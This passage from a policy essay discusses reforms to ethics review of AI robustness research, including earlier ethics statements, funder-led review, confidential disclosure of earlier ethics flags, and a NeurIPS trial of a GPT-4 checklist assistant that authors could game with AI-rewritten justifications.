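Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require a short ethics submission before the full paper, when authors can still change their data and experiments. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, suggest a lighter version in which authors submit the statement with their abstract registration, a week before the paper is due. This gives authors enough time to improve the statement, but rarely enough to repeat an experiment.

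Review could help robustness researchers a good deal at the start of a project, when they can still decide whether to train on faces, whether a detector should mark people in disguise, and which protective tools to test. But finding people to do it is difficult. Several junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee about their ideas, but at least four senior researchers thought that committees could not handle the work. An earlier advice service had closed because few people used it.

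Funders may be better placed than conferences to review these assessments. Deng and colleagues describe a process that Stanford researchers developed in 2020, in which applicants must consider their project's effects on society before they can receive money. Few researchers will ignore a question they must answer to get a grant, and their answers can still affect the project. However, a military or police funder may want the use that worries the reviewer, so someone independent of the funder should do the review.

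### Disclosing earlier flags

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue without seeing the old reviews or scores, and the other reviewers would not learn about the flag.

Doupé notes that in 2016 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required authors who submitted more than three papers to attach all earlier reviews and describe what they had changed. This is a precedent for the new proposal, which is much less demanding.

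One objection is that a mistaken flag would follow a paper from conference to conference. Being able to dispute the flag gives authors some protection, and so does having a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier verdict. Authors could also hide a flag. A conference could check ICLR's public reviews for one, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

Disclosure probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any proposed reform. Authors need to write only a few lines, and they no longer gain by waiting for a panel that happens to miss a concern. But disclosure doesn't address concerns that no reviewer raised, so it would help with robustness papers only if reviewers had flagged them.

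### Checking statements with language models

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 NeurIPS trial of a GPT-4 tool that compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors submitted 234 papers to the tool. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found it useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

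GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would make far fewer mistakes. But Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could raise their scores by having AI rewrite their justifications, even with invented content, and that problem is harder to solve with better models. When authors used the tool twice, their justifications tended to become much longer, which may or may not mean the research had improved. If one model writes the statement and another approves it, the authors may never think about the protester.

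Language models would be more useful for looking things up than for grading prose. A model could check whether the training data contains people, find earlier methods with public code, compare the claimed contribution with the results, and list patents that cite the work the paper builds on. It could also search the paper for people who might want the system to fail, which would have turned up the T-shirt in the paper by Chen and colleagues.
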